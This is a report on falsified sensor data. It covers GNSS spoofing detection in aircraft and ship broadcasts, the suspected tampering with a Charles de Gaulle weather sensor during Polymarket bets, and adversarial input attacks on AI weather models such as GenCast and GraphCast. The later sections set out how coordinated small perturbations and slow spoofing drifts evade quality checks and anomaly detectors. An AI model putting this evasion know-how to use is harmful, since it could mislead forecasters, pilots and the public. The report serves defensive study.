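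These figures count lost signals. A spoofed receiver that keeps calculating a position has not lost its signal, so the flight may not appear in the count. Other spoofed flights do appear, because many spoofers jam the real signals first. We therefore can't infer from the nearly level rate from 2024 to 2025 whether spoofing rose or fell. IATA was still developing a separate measure of spoofing.

Boeing's monitoring software covered 305,510 flights by 841 Boeing 777s and 45 Boeing 787s, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30% of the flights had some symptom of interference. Of these, 72% lost the satellite signal, 19% had position errors and 9% had errors in the date or time.

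That is about 213 flights with signal loss per 1,000, nearly four times IATA's rate. These long-haul aircraft probably cross conflict regions more often than the average airliner, and Boeing's category also includes flights on which the receiver merely tracked too few satellites. Position errors affected about 56 flights per 1,000. Some of these may not be spoofing, because the category also includes poor vertical accuracy.

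Most receivers recovered before landing, but 12% of those with a position error and 23% of those with a date or time error did not. Roughly 1,900 flights therefore landed with the wrong date or time. The share of receivers that recovered from time errors ranged from 45% for one type on the 777 to 93% for the type on the 787. Murphy warns against ranking the types, because they flew through different areas. But if the equipment explains part of the gap, differences between two airlines' data may be partly due to their receivers.

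*Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* (Romano, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports Stanford measurements from ADS-B in which the daily number of spoofing events rose from 2022 to 2025, but the share of flight minutes with spoofing fell between 2024 and 2025. The paper suggests that spoofing around Israel may have decreased. The number of events can rise while the share of affected flight minutes falls if new events occur where there is little air traffic and spoofing decreases on busy routes.

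Flight minutes also depend on where airlines choose to fly. In late April and early May 2025, a time of air combat between India and Pakistan, spoofing seemed to disappear from the border between them. Lo and colleagues think it more likely that airliners were avoiding the area, leaving no broadcasts to reveal the spoofing.

### Why the quality indicators stay high

Each aircraft also broadcasts indicators of how reliable its reported position is. The Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) gives a radius within which the true position should lie, and the Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) gives the expected accuracy. US rules require a NIC of at least 7 (a radius under 0.2 nautical miles) and a NACp of at least 8 (an accuracy better than 0.05 nautical miles, or about 93 metres).

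Analysts often discard positions with low values on quality indicators such as the Navigation Integrity Category (NIC), and public interference maps use low values to find jamming. IATA recommends that air traffic control systems alert controllers when the indicators drop sharply. These checks work well against jamming. For example, aircraft report low NIC values up to about 250 kilometres from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic.

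Spoofing is harder to catch this way because the indicators depend on the receiver's own calculation. If the counterfeit signals are clear and consistent, the receiver can report high accuracy for a position that is off by 100 kilometres. An analyst who keeps only the reports with good indicators would keep the false position and might discard a real one that is slightly inaccurate.

### The Northeast Asia study

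Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, looked for false positions without relying on the indicators. They used 607 million ADS-B reports from 8,015 aircraft over Northeast Asia. Receivers in the OpenSky Network, many of them run by volunteers, logged these reports from December 2025 to February 2026.

The method first screens reports by speed. A Kalman filter, which predicts each position from earlier ones and adjusts with every new report, estimates the aircraft's apparent speed. The researchers mark a report as suspect if that speed exceeds 650 metres per second, compared with about 250 for a cruising airliner.

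Many suspect reports contain a correct position and a wrong time. For example, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second might send two positions half a second and 125 metres apart. One ground station logs the first position, and another, whose clock is 0.4 seconds behind, logs the second. The log then shows the aircraft moving 125 metres in a tenth of a second, or 1,250 metres per second, although the aircraft and its receiver are working correctly.

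To remove such clock errors, the researchers test whether the position fits the aircraft's track. They fit a smooth curve through neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, leaving out the suspect one, and measure how far the suspect position lies from the curve. A wrong clock does not move the position off the track, so the distance stays small. The limit adapts to how much the aircraft's ordinary reports scatter:

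limit = exp(μ + 2.33σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the distances for nearby ordinary reports. About 1% of ordinary reports should exceed the limit. If their typical distance is 20 metres and σ is 0.8, the limit is about 130 metres.

A second test measures the distance between the suspect position and the previous one and sets a limit in the same way. The researchers confirm an anomaly only if the report fails both tests.

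The last step is to look for anomalies on several aircraft at once. The software groups anomalies that lie within 35 kilometres horizontally, 2.5 kilometres vertically and 75 minutes of each other. It requires more anomalies to form a cluster where traffic is heavy, because chance groupings are more likely there. Under the study's formula, the minimum for a grid cell of about 100 square kilometres is two anomalies with one aircraft an hour, four with ten and six with thirty. Every cluster must include at least two aircraft.

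South Korea issued an official warning to pilots that GPS was unreliable in the Incheon flight information region, valid from 29 December to 31 January. The researchers compared their results before, during and after that period.

| | 1–28 December | 29 December–31 January (warning valid) | 1–28 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position reports (millions) | 232.5 | 211.7 | 162.7 |
| Suspect reports | 4,836 | 54,309 | 5,500 |
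| Confirmed anomalies | 65 | 3,065 | 219 |
| Share with good NIC | 76.9% | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Event clusters | 0 | 250 | 19 |
| Clusters by an earlier method | 56 | 47 | 30 |

The method found 250 clusters during the warning and none before it. Confirmed anomalies rose from about 0.3 to 14.5 per million reports. The earlier method, which Stanford researchers published in 2024, looks for jumps and clusters but does not check the track. It found more clusters before the warning than during it, so clock errors probably produced many of those clusters.

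During the warning, 99.5% of the 3,065 confirmed anomalies had a good NIC and 99.7% had a good NACp. A filter that used NIC alone would have caught about 14 of them. These percentages apply to sudden jumps, which happen when a receiver accepts a false signal, so they do not show that the indicators fail against jamming.

One cluster, on 5 January, was about 30 kilometres south of Seoul. Six of the 14 aircraft that passed through the area had confirmed anomalies, at altitudes between 6.5 and 10.4 kilometres. A fault in one aircraft can't explain anomalies in six. The other eight may have had different receivers or antennas, so an unaffected aircraft does not prove that the signal was clean.

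### What the study can miss

The warning gives a period and does not identify individual spoofing events, so nobody knows how many of the 250 clusters were real or how many events the method missed. The warning covered only the Incheon region, while the study area also included parts of China and Japan. The 19 clusters in February may be false alarms, or the interference may have continued after the warning expired. Park and colleagues suggest checking the timing against independent monitoring of the satellite signals.

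The track test removed 4,767 suspect reports before the warning and 50,510 during it. The study does not explain this tenfold increase, and there is no obvious reason for it if the reports were all ordinary clock errors. Interference may also have disturbed the ground receivers' clocks, since some take their time from satellites. Or the test may have removed positions that really were false. When spoofing continues for several minutes, the neighbouring reports are false too, so the curve follows the false track and a false position fits it well. If the test did remove such positions, the study undercounts them.

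The speed screen also misses slow drifts. Suppose a spoofer moves the reported position sideways at 10 metres per second while the aircraft flies forward at 250. The apparent speed is √(250² + 10²), or about 250.2 metres per second, which looks normal. After ten minutes, the position is six kilometres wrong. Spoofing used to defend against drones does not usually need to be this gradual, but someone who wanted to mislead an aircraft or an analyst might use a slow drift.

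Jamming before spoofing can also hide a jump in position. If an aircraft sends no position for ten minutes, its next reported position would have to be about 390 kilometres from the last one to imply a speed of 650 metres per second. Near Kaliningrad, some aircraft first lose their position to jamming and then report a false one, so a screen based on speed alone could miss even a large error.

### Finding the real track

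After a false position is detected, the true one still has to be estimated. Stanford's public tool does this by interpolating between the last good position before the spoofing and the first good one after it. This works if the aircraft flies straight. If it turns to avoid a storm or another aircraft, the estimated track leaves out that manoeuvre, which a safety analyst might want to study.

A better method is multilateration, which calculates a transmitter's location from its signal's arrival times at several ground stations, without relying on the position in the message. Lo and colleagues used multilateration data to follow an Embraer jet that changed direction near Kaliningrad while its own reported positions were missing or false. The method needs several stations within range, so it is seldom available over oceans or thinly populated areas.

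Comparing satellite altitude with pressure altitude requires data from only one aircraft. The difference between the two normally changes gradually, so a sudden change suggests spoofing. As far as the Stanford researchers know, none of the public spoofing maps they discuss uses this check yet.

### The same problem at sea

Ships broadcast their satellite positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which works much like ADS-B. AIS gives even less information about the quality of a position, with a single bit marking its accuracy as high or low. Researchers therefore look for impossible movements that several ships share.

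In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) examined more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. They looked for ships that appeared on land, moved faster than 60 knots or were more than five kilometres from their predicted position. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of the points in a 30-minute window were abnormal. They found 31 hotspots, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing.

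The strict rules kept false alarms low. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method flagged at most 1% of the vessels. But the results depend heavily on the rules. At its monthly peak, the hotspot near the Canary Islands included seven vessels under the strict definition and 403 when a single abnormal point was enough to count a vessel. The method also misses displacements of less than five kilometres, even though errors that small can run a ship aground.

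False positions can be useful safety data. In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and investigators and the shipping press linked the accident to spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false tracks at the same place in data from January, a warning that an analyst would have lost by deleting those positions as errors.

Some data providers filter out implausible positions before analysts see the data. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a feed with as little filtering as possible. It counts a possible spoofing event only if the reported positions of at least two ships jump from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres. The study found repeated events in the Baltic, the Black Sea and near Murmansk, and one in Moscow, probably involving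 boats on the river.

The unfiltered feed also contained many faults unrelated to spoofing. Some ships shared placeholder identity numbers, and some jumps ran exactly north–south or east–west, as they would if a transmission error had changed one coordinate. The researchers removed these, but ships around Amsterdam still passed every test. Their pattern seemed to recur daily, with occasional jumps as far as Africa. Winkel and colleagues treat the Amsterdam cases as probable data errors and conclude that ship broadcasts alone cannot prove spoofing.

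## The suspected tampering with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

Someone may be able to falsify a temperature reading just by warming the air around the thermometer, without the kind of transmitter needed to spoof satellite signals. French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered in April 2026 with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle, the largest airport in Paris. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service, and its readings help the airport operate safely. At the time, Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, also used the readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

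### Two evening spikes

At about 7 p.m. on 6 April, the station's temperature jumped by about 4°C and then dropped again. It reached 22°C after an afternoon that had averaged 18°C, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes station data from 15 April in which the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon, began to fall, and then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The humidity dropped abruptly at around the same time. Euronews (2026) dates this second spike to 19 April, the day Polymarket changed stations, but the other accounts agree on 15 April.

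A very short spike can decide a bet on the day's maximum. The spike on 15 April raised the maximum by 3.1°C, but if the temperature fell as quickly as it had risen, it raised the day's average by only about 0.04°C. Flight data monitoring has a similar weakness when it judges a landing by its highest acceleration, because one false sample can decide the result.

On 15 April, one trader bet $119 that the day's highest temperature would not be 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The payout implies a market probability of about 1 in 180. On 6 April, an account less than a month old won nearly $14,000 with a stake of $735, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) attributes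 about $34,000 in winnings to one unknown user, but the winning accounts on the two days had different names, and nobody has publicly shown that the same person controlled both.

A big win is weak evidence of tampering, since anyone who bets on an unlikely temperature at long odds makes a lot of money if it occurs. The trader's behaviour on 15 April is more suspicious. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that the winning stake was 20 times the trader's typical one, which would put the usual bet at around $6. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. This behaviour suggests the trader may have expected the spike, but it doesn't show who caused it.

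### The complaint and the investigation

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both spikes to Météo-France, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather intelligence firm. The firm certifies data for parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement meets an agreed condition, without proof of loss. Hallali was watching this station closely because the firm has clients at the airport. Polymarket traders also questioned the results on a weather forum. The two days' contracts had attracted about $1.4 million in bets, which gave many people a reason to check a single evening's temperature.

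Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system. In a statement to DL News, it cited physical findings on one of its instruments as well as the sensor data. Physical evidence would make the case much stronger than unusual readings alone, but the agency declined to give details.

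On 28 August, Wertz (2026) reported in *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* that the case was with police and prosecutors and still under investigation. No arrest, charge or official finding about the cause had become public by then.

The popular explanation, that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer, began as speculation on online forums. Others there suggested a lighter, and nobody has confirmed either. Hallali told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor housing for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees without leaving an obvious trace, so the theory is plausible. Exhaust from a vehicle parked next to the station might also warm the sensor by accident, but this would have had to happen on two evenings within ten days, and it would not obviously explain the physical findings. Deliberate tampering is therefore more likely, though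 still unproven.

On 19 April, Polymarket began using the station at Paris–Le Bourget airport for its Paris bets. Engadget reports that the sensor itself was moved, which may be a misunderstanding of this change. The switch removed one motive for tampering at Charles de Gaulle, but the bets still depended on a single station. The median reading from three stations would be harder to manipulate, because heating one sensor would hardly change it.

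### Four checks on the same reading

Weather services use software to check readings from unattended stations. *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations* (Zahumenský, 2004) proposed a set of such checks to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate. The checks cover gross errors, changes over time and consistency between related measurements. A WMO expert team recommended the proposal for two WMO guides.

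These checks need data from only one station, so they can run in real time. *NORDKLIM*, the Norwegian Meteorological Institute's review of Nordic practice, distinguishes them from spatial checks, which compare several stations. The table applies four common checks to the 15 April spike.

| Check | What the software compares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible range | The value with fixed upper and lower limits | Pass |
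| Rate of change | The value with earlier ones | Depends on the interval |
| Internal consistency | Temperature with humidity | Probably pass |
| Nearby stations | The value with others in the area | Fail |

The range check is the weakest here, because 21.9°C is an ordinary temperature for a spring day in Paris. Any limit low enough to reject it would also reject genuine readings from warm afternoons.

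A rate-of-change check depends on the interval between readings as much as on the limit. The temperature rose by 5°C in 12 minutes, an average of 0.42°C a minute. A check that flagged any reading more than 3°C away from the reading one minute earlier would miss a steady rise at that rate. It would catch the spike only if more than 3°C of the rise came within a single minute.

If the software applied the same 3°C limit to readings ten minutes apart, it would flag the spike, which was a difference of about 4.2°C. But it would also flag many real events, since a thunderstorm can cool the air by more than 3°C in ten minutes. A weather service could set a stricter limit for evening rises than for falls, because sudden warming in the evening is much rarer. It can still happen, for example in a heat burst, when dry air sinks rapidly from a weakening thunderstorm and can warm the air near the ground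 by several degrees within minutes.

The drop in humidity might seem to show that the temperature was false, but it is what we would expect if the air around the sensor really did get warmer. Relative humidity compares the water vapour in the air with the maximum possible at that temperature:

relative humidity = 100 × e / e_s(T)

Here e is the actual pressure of the water vapour, and e_s(T) is its maximum at temperature T. That maximum is about 19.2 hectopascals at 16.9°C and 26.2 at 21.9°C. Heating the air without adding water leaves e unchanged, so the relative humidity falls to 19.2/26.2, or about 73%, of its earlier value. A relative humidity of 60% before the spike would fall to about 44%.

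A simple thermometer fault would not affect a separate humidity sensor, so the drop in relative humidity is evidence against such a fault, unless the station calculated relative humidity from the temperature. But a hairdryer and a natural flow of warm air can both lower relative humidity, so comparing the temperature and humidity readings would probably reveal no contradiction in either case.

A more useful comparison would include the wind and the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense. Warming the air in place leaves the dew point unchanged, while air arriving from elsewhere usually has a different one. A heat burst also tends to bring strong gusts. If the temperature jumped by 5°C in the evening while the wind and dew point stayed steady, a local heat source would be the more likely cause.

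Nearby stations provide the clearest evidence. Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the 15 April spike, and Hallali also described the jump as absent from every neighbouring observation. Software can make this comparison by estimating the temperature from the other stations and dividing the difference by the usual error of such estimates:

z = (reading − estimate) / usual error

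If the estimate from neighbouring stations is 16.8°C and the usual error is 0.8°C, a reading of 21.9°C has a z-score of about 6.4. Many services would investigate a much lower score.

This check has limits too. A shower or a patch of fog can affect one station and miss the next. Data from neighbouring stations may also arrive after the airport has sent out its reading. Someone who made smaller changes, or altered several stations together, could pass all four checks.

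A safety analyst can later check the airport's readings against the outside temperatures that aircraft record. If twenty aircraft that took off that evening recorded about 17°C just after leaving the ground, the analyst could safely reject an airport report of 22°C.

### What an airport uses the readings for

Pilots and controllers use the station's readings of temperature, wind and visibility for take-offs and landings. Hallali told Insurance Journal that the data also help determine which runways are in use and how controllers route and space aircraft, and that an error can be dangerous.

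The danger of a false weather reading depends on which measurement is wrong and in which direction. Warm air is less dense, so the wings produce less lift and the engines less thrust, and an aircraft needs a longer runway or a lighter load. A rise of 5°C reduces the density by about 1.7%, which has roughly the same effect as moving the airport 600 feet higher. If the temperature reading is falsely high, the crew will plan for worse performance than they get, which wastes some fuel or payload but leaves a larger safety margin. A falsely low reading makes the margin smaller.

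A falsely high reading could do more harm in winter. If the true temperature is −1°C and the station shows 4°C, the crew and ground staff may underestimate the risk of ice. They have other ways to notice the risk, including the aircraft's own thermometer and visible frost on the wings.

A false air pressure reading would be even more serious, because it would shift the displayed altitude of every aircraft using the airport's pressure setting. The reports about Charles de Gaulle don't mention tampering with the pressure readings, and neither temperature spike is known to have harmed a flight.

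### When a reading is worth money

Less than three weeks before the first spike, *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), an article on the technology news site Techdirt, warned about the general problem. It applies Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Engineers design airport weather stations to withstand rain, frost and direct sunlight, but they have little reason to expect that a stranger could win $21,000 if a station reads a few degrees too high one evening.

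In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska describes earlier attempts to cheat at weather betting. In 1871, the *New York Times* reported that speculators sometimes blocked the pipes used in rain betting. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. Others in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers.

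The Weather Bureau responded by asking newspapers to reject any report with erasures. This could expose a change made on the way to the newspaper, but not a false number written down by the official. Digital signatures today likewise can't detect a reading that was already false when it was signed.

Insurance can create the same motive as betting. According to the US Justice Department, two ranchers in southeastern Colorado blocked or damaged rain gauges so that they recorded less rain than had fallen. The ranchers had federal crop insurance that paid out when measured rainfall in an area was low. They pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $6.6 million to resolve the criminal and civil cases. Their tampering was therefore clearly deliberate, whereas in Paris deliberate tampering is only suspected.

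The two cases call for different checks. A temperature bet can be decided by a few minutes of readings, and tampering leaves a sharp spike in the data. Rainfall insurance depends on totals over weeks or months. A blocked gauge shows no rain, which is normal in a dry region, so range and rate-of-change checks would not flag it. Even comparing it with nearby gauges proves little on a single day, because a storm can soak one ranch and miss the next. It is more suspicious if the same gauge shows no rain through many storms that nearby gauges record, so the software has to compare running totals over a long period.

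People are betting more money on weather readings. Kalshi, a competitor of Polymarket, told Wertz that trading in its weather and climate contracts had risen by 500% in 2026 from a year earlier and was heading for $1.1 billion a year. In August, Kalshi made an agreement with The Weather Company to improve the data it uses to settle these contracts. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reported that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July. It is unclear whether the sensor case played any part.

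Betting sites have to tell their customers which weather station settles a contract, so a weather service can look up which of its stations people are betting on. It could then put a camera or a second thermometer at those stations and check their readings more closely in the hours before a bet closes.

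## Small changes to weather observations that mislead AI forecasts

A weather forecast draws on millions of readings, so falsifying one by heating the air around a thermometer is not enough to change it. An attacker has to alter many readings, but each alteration can then be very small. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes such an attack on GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. The attack manipulates the model's inputs rather than poisoning its training data. In the experiments, changes that looked like ordinary measurement noise made the model forecast false extreme weather events or miss real ones.

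Airlines use forecasts to plan routes and fuel. Safety analysts use gridded weather data to reconstruct conditions where no airport station measured them.

### From scattered observations to a grid

A global forecast starts from a description of the atmosphere at one moment on a regular grid. A grid with one point per degree of latitude and longitude has about 65,000 points, each with around 80 values for temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at different heights. Observations rarely fall exactly on these points. They come from land stations, buoys, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites, which supply about 90% of the data. Weather services merge these observations with a short forecast made from earlier grids, a process called data assimilation.

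The software looks for an estimate that is close to both the observations and the short forecast. For a single temperature, it chooses the value x that minimises

(x − f)² / σ_f² + (x − y)² / σ_y²

Here f is the short forecast, y is the reading, and σ_f and σ_y are their usual errors. The solution is

x = f + (y − f) × σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_y²)

Suppose the short forecast is 15°C with a usual error of 1°C, and a satellite reading is 17°C with a usual error of 2°C. The reading gets a weight of 20%, so the grid value is 15.4°C. With ten independent readings of this quality, each gets a weight of about 7%, so falsifying one by 1°C moves the grid value by about 0.07°C.

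In practice, assimilation estimates millions of values together, and a reading at one place also affects neighbouring points and related quantities. The software rejects readings that are too far from the short-range forecast. This should catch many large errors, such as a temperature report from an aircraft whose spoofed position puts it in the wrong country.

The finished grid still contains errors. Weather services can estimate the usual size of these errors, but not the exact error at any one point. The attack on GenCast makes changes that are hard to tell apart from these errors.

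### How GenCast makes a forecast

Traditional forecasting models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will develop, which takes a supercomputer. AI models learn from past grids how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. GenCast takes the two latest grids, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours later. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and repeats this to forecast days ahead.

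GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts each prediction from random noise and refines the noise in about 20 steps until it looks like a realistic state of the atmosphere. Different noise gives a slightly different forecast, so forecasters run the model many times to produce a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, and use the spread to judge how certain the forecast is. When Imgrund and colleagues chose GenCast, it was more accurate than the leading physics-based ensemble, including for extreme weather.

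### The attack

The attacker chooses a region and a false forecast for it. Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker has a complete copy of the model, which is realistic because developers have published most of the leading AI weather models. The attacker does not know the current grids in advance and has to predict them from older ones.

The attacker may then add small changes to both input grids. For each quantity, such as temperature at one height, the standard deviation of the changes must stay below a limit that is smaller than the quantity's expected variation. The changes to each quantity must also average zero, because a weather service could notice if all of a satellite's readings became slightly too warm.

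Such small changes can have a large effect because the attacker coordinates them. For small changes, the effect on the forecast is approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each δ is the change to one input value, and each g is how strongly the forecast responds to that value. Random changes mostly cancel out. If all the responses are equally strong, the total effect of random changes to n values grows with √n, while the total effect of coordinated changes, which all push the forecast in the desired direction, grows with n. With 10,000 values, coordinated changes are about 100 times as effective as random noise of the same size. If about half the responses are positive and half negative, the coordinated changes also average roughly zero.

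Anyone with a copy of an AI model can calculate these responses, because developers use the same kind of calculation to train it. GenCast's many refinement steps make an exact calculation impractical, so Imgrund and colleagues approximate it using a few representative steps.

The study tested the attack at many locations and dates, with heavy rain, strong wind and extreme heat as targets. For each type of event, it compares the average change in the forecast with the threshold for an extreme event. The average changes were large enough to trigger warnings, but the study doesn't give a success rate for each type, so it is unclear how often a single attempt would fail.

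The attack could also hide a real event. Using data from August 2005, the researchers changed Hurricane Katrina's forecast track so that it missed New Orleans. Such a forecast could delay an evacuation, which makes it more dangerous than a forecast of an invented storm.

### What "less than 0.1%" means

According to the study's summary, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with a single satellite. The percentages behind this claim, 0.08% and 0.25% in different settings, measure the size of the added noise relative to the background error (the usual error of the short forecast), not the share of readings altered. The attack can make small changes all over the globe.

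These percentages are so low partly because the variances of independent errors add. If the attacker's changes have a standard deviation equal to 4% of that of the existing noise, the total standard deviation becomes √(1 + 0.04²), or about 1.0008, times the original, an increase of 0.08%. Changes equal to 7% increase it by about 0.25%.

### Why ordinary checks miss the changes

A range check has to accept ordinary noise, or it would reject good data every day. If the noise follows a bell curve, a check that flags values more than three standard deviations from the expected one will flag about 2,700 of a million genuine values. If an attacker adds independent changes equal to 7% of the noise, the check will flag about 2,765. Nearly all the altered values pass, and the 65 extra alarms look like the others.

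Comparing neighbouring stations was the best check for the temperature spike at Charles de Gaulle, where the false reading differed from the estimate by several times the usual error. In the attack on GenCast, a typical change might increase a value's difference from the estimate from 0.50 to 0.57 times the usual error, and no reasonable limit would flag the altered value but accept the original.

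In theory, an analyst who pooled a million independent values could measure the overall noise to within about 0.07%, precisely enough to detect an increase of 0.25%. But errors at neighbouring points are correlated, and the normal level of noise changes with the weather and the available observations. To detect the increase, the analyst would have to know that normal level to within a fraction of a percent.

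Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect the altered data under theoretically ideal conditions. The detection rate stayed below 3.1%, which is strong evidence against relying on noise statistics alone. The test did not cover checks that use other information, such as a second forecast model or a record of who handled the data.

### From the grid back to the satellite

The experiments changed the grid after assimilation. An attacker who controls a satellite can change only its raw readings, and the assimilation software then determines how much those readings affect the grid. In the example with ten readings, moving the grid value by 0.07°C required falsifying one reading by 1°C. Larger changes are easier to detect, and the software may reject them.

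Satellites also don't measure most of the grid's values directly. Many record radiation at several wavelengths, and each reading depends on temperature and moisture through a deep layer of air. An attacker would have to find false readings that still produce the desired pattern at many heights after the assimilation software blends them with other data. This may be possible for only some patterns. Until somebody runs the attack through a full assimilation system, the comparison with a single satellite remains an estimate.

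An attacker would also have to get control of satellite data. Imgrund and colleagues list insider sabotage, tampering with transmissions, break-ins at ground stations and manipulation by the state that operates the satellite as ways to do this. Several governments with conflicting interests operate the nearly one hundred weather satellites in use. A polar-orbiting satellite passes over almost every place about twice a day, so one operator could alter data for most of the grid.

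Some evidence suggests that attackers could feed false observations into forecasting systems. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) simulated a satellite with a compromised part from a supplier. The part sent false sensor data in the right format and at the right times, and the ground station accepted it. In a real incident in 2014, attackers broke into four websites of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and temporarily disrupted its satellite images. Disrupting images is much easier than altering data precisely enough to steer a forecast, so the NOAA case shows only that attackers have reached such systems.

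### Repeating the attack on heavy rain

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), a team at Chiba University in Japan, have since used the same attack to study whether people could one day weaken extreme rain by making small changes to the atmosphere. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, they compared the attack with their own method, using all 219 extreme rain events worldwide in 2022 that met their criterion.

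The attack could change only temperature and wind, and only in one of the two input grids. It still reduced the forecast rain in the target areas by about 95% over the next 12 hours, and every grid point that had been above the threshold for extreme rain fell below it. This test confirms the central result for hiding heavy rain in GenCast, but it did not cover invented storms or forecasts several days ahead.

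The altered forecasts looked wrong in other ways. In some cases, the rain almost vanished without increasing anywhere nearby. Ueyama and colleagues would expect a nearby increase if the wind had carried the moisture elsewhere. The largest changes to temperature and wind were high in the atmosphere, but this kind of rain forms mainly lower down. The attack also disturbed the forecast outside the target area at least four times as much as the team's own method did. A forecaster who looked at the whole map might notice some of this.

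The team also put the altered data into GraphCast, another Google model with a different design. The forecast rainfall decreased in the examples from India and Brazil, but not by enough in the one from Japan. An attacker therefore may not need to know which model a weather service uses, but three examples are too few to say how often an attack designed for one model works on another.

Ueyama and colleagues did not test a physics-based model. Such models need wind, pressure and temperature to be in balance at the start, and they note that unbalanced changes may quickly die out in these models. If these changes do, a physics-based forecast from the same altered grid would still show the rain.

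### The FourCastNet study

In December 2025, Arif, Chen and colleagues attacked Nvidia's AI model FourCastNet in *Forecasting Fails*, also assuming complete access to the model. They first allowed changes to all 20 weather quantities in the input and made a 24-hour temperature forecast resemble the conditions predicted for 120 hours ahead. They then got a similar result by changing only the temperature near the ground.

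A third attack changed temperatures only over South America. It altered the forecast there but not elsewhere, though the result did not fully match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model dilutes a local change by mixing in information from neighbouring areas. The study gives examples but does not measure how often the attacks succeed.

The study calls the changes imperceptible because they are smaller in total than random noise that the model tolerates well. The temperature attack is 56.5% as large as that noise in total. But the attack changes only one quantity, while the noise is spread over 20, so the attack works out at about 0.76 standard deviations per temperature value, compared with 0.3 for the noise. Surface temperature has a standard deviation of about 21°C across the globe and seasons, so if the study scaled its data in the usual way, a typical change was around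 16°C. An ordinary comparison with nearby stations would easily catch a change that large.

FourCastNet is thus clearly sensitive to coordinated changes, but the study is weak evidence that an attacker could hide them.

### Moving a hurricane

Hurricane forecasts are a harder target because the attacker has to control a storm's forecast position for days. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, tested such an attack on GraphCast using ten major storms. They let individual input values change by up to three standard deviations, far more than in the GenCast attack. GraphCast forecast nine and a half days ahead, and separate software traced the storm's path in the forecast.

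The study counted the attack as successful for about 65% of the false tracks. The attack worked less well when the false track was far from the original. For Hurricane Zeta in 2020, it matched false tracks that were on average 180 and 240 kilometres from the original, but failed at 480 and 755 kilometres. The study counts a track as matched if at least half its points are within two degrees, or about 220 kilometres, of the false track, so even the unaltered forecast might have counted as a match at the shortest distance.

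Making Zeta disappear from the forecast was easier than moving it far away. With the farthest target location, the storm disappeared from its original track but did not appear on the false one.

The large changes also left obvious traces. Some altered values put the 500-hectopascal pressure level, in the middle of the atmosphere, over 400 metres higher than anywhere in the real data from 285 storms. A simple range check could catch this. Deng and colleagues think a tighter limit on the changes would prevent such values, but it would also give the attacker less control over the forecast storm.

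The same team had more success when it altered the finished forecast instead of the weather data, matching 75% of the false tracks. An attacker inside a weather service's network might therefore prefer to change the forecast file, and protecting the observations would not prevent that.

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked a finer-grid version of GraphCast and could control the tracks of tropical cyclones. However, the resulting storms lacked realistic changes in temperature and wind over short distances. AI forecasts already tend to blur such details, and the attack made the blurring worse. Forecasters can look for this extra blurring as another sign of an attack, though it is subtle.

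### Can software learn to recognise an attack?

Several groups have tried general anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data looks like and flag anything unusual. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them against its own attack on an adapted FourCastNet. The attack puts most of its changes into fine detail, where they disturb the overall weather pattern least.

| Detector | Altered inputs caught | Alarms that were correct |
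|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 7% | 66% |
| Local outlier factor | 53% | 64% |
| Isolation forest | 95% | 65% |

The isolation forest raises many false alarms, which makes it less impressive than it looks. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, the forest flagged about half of the clean ones. A weather service that assimilates data four times a day produces 1,460 grids a year, so at that rate it would get more than 700 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them.

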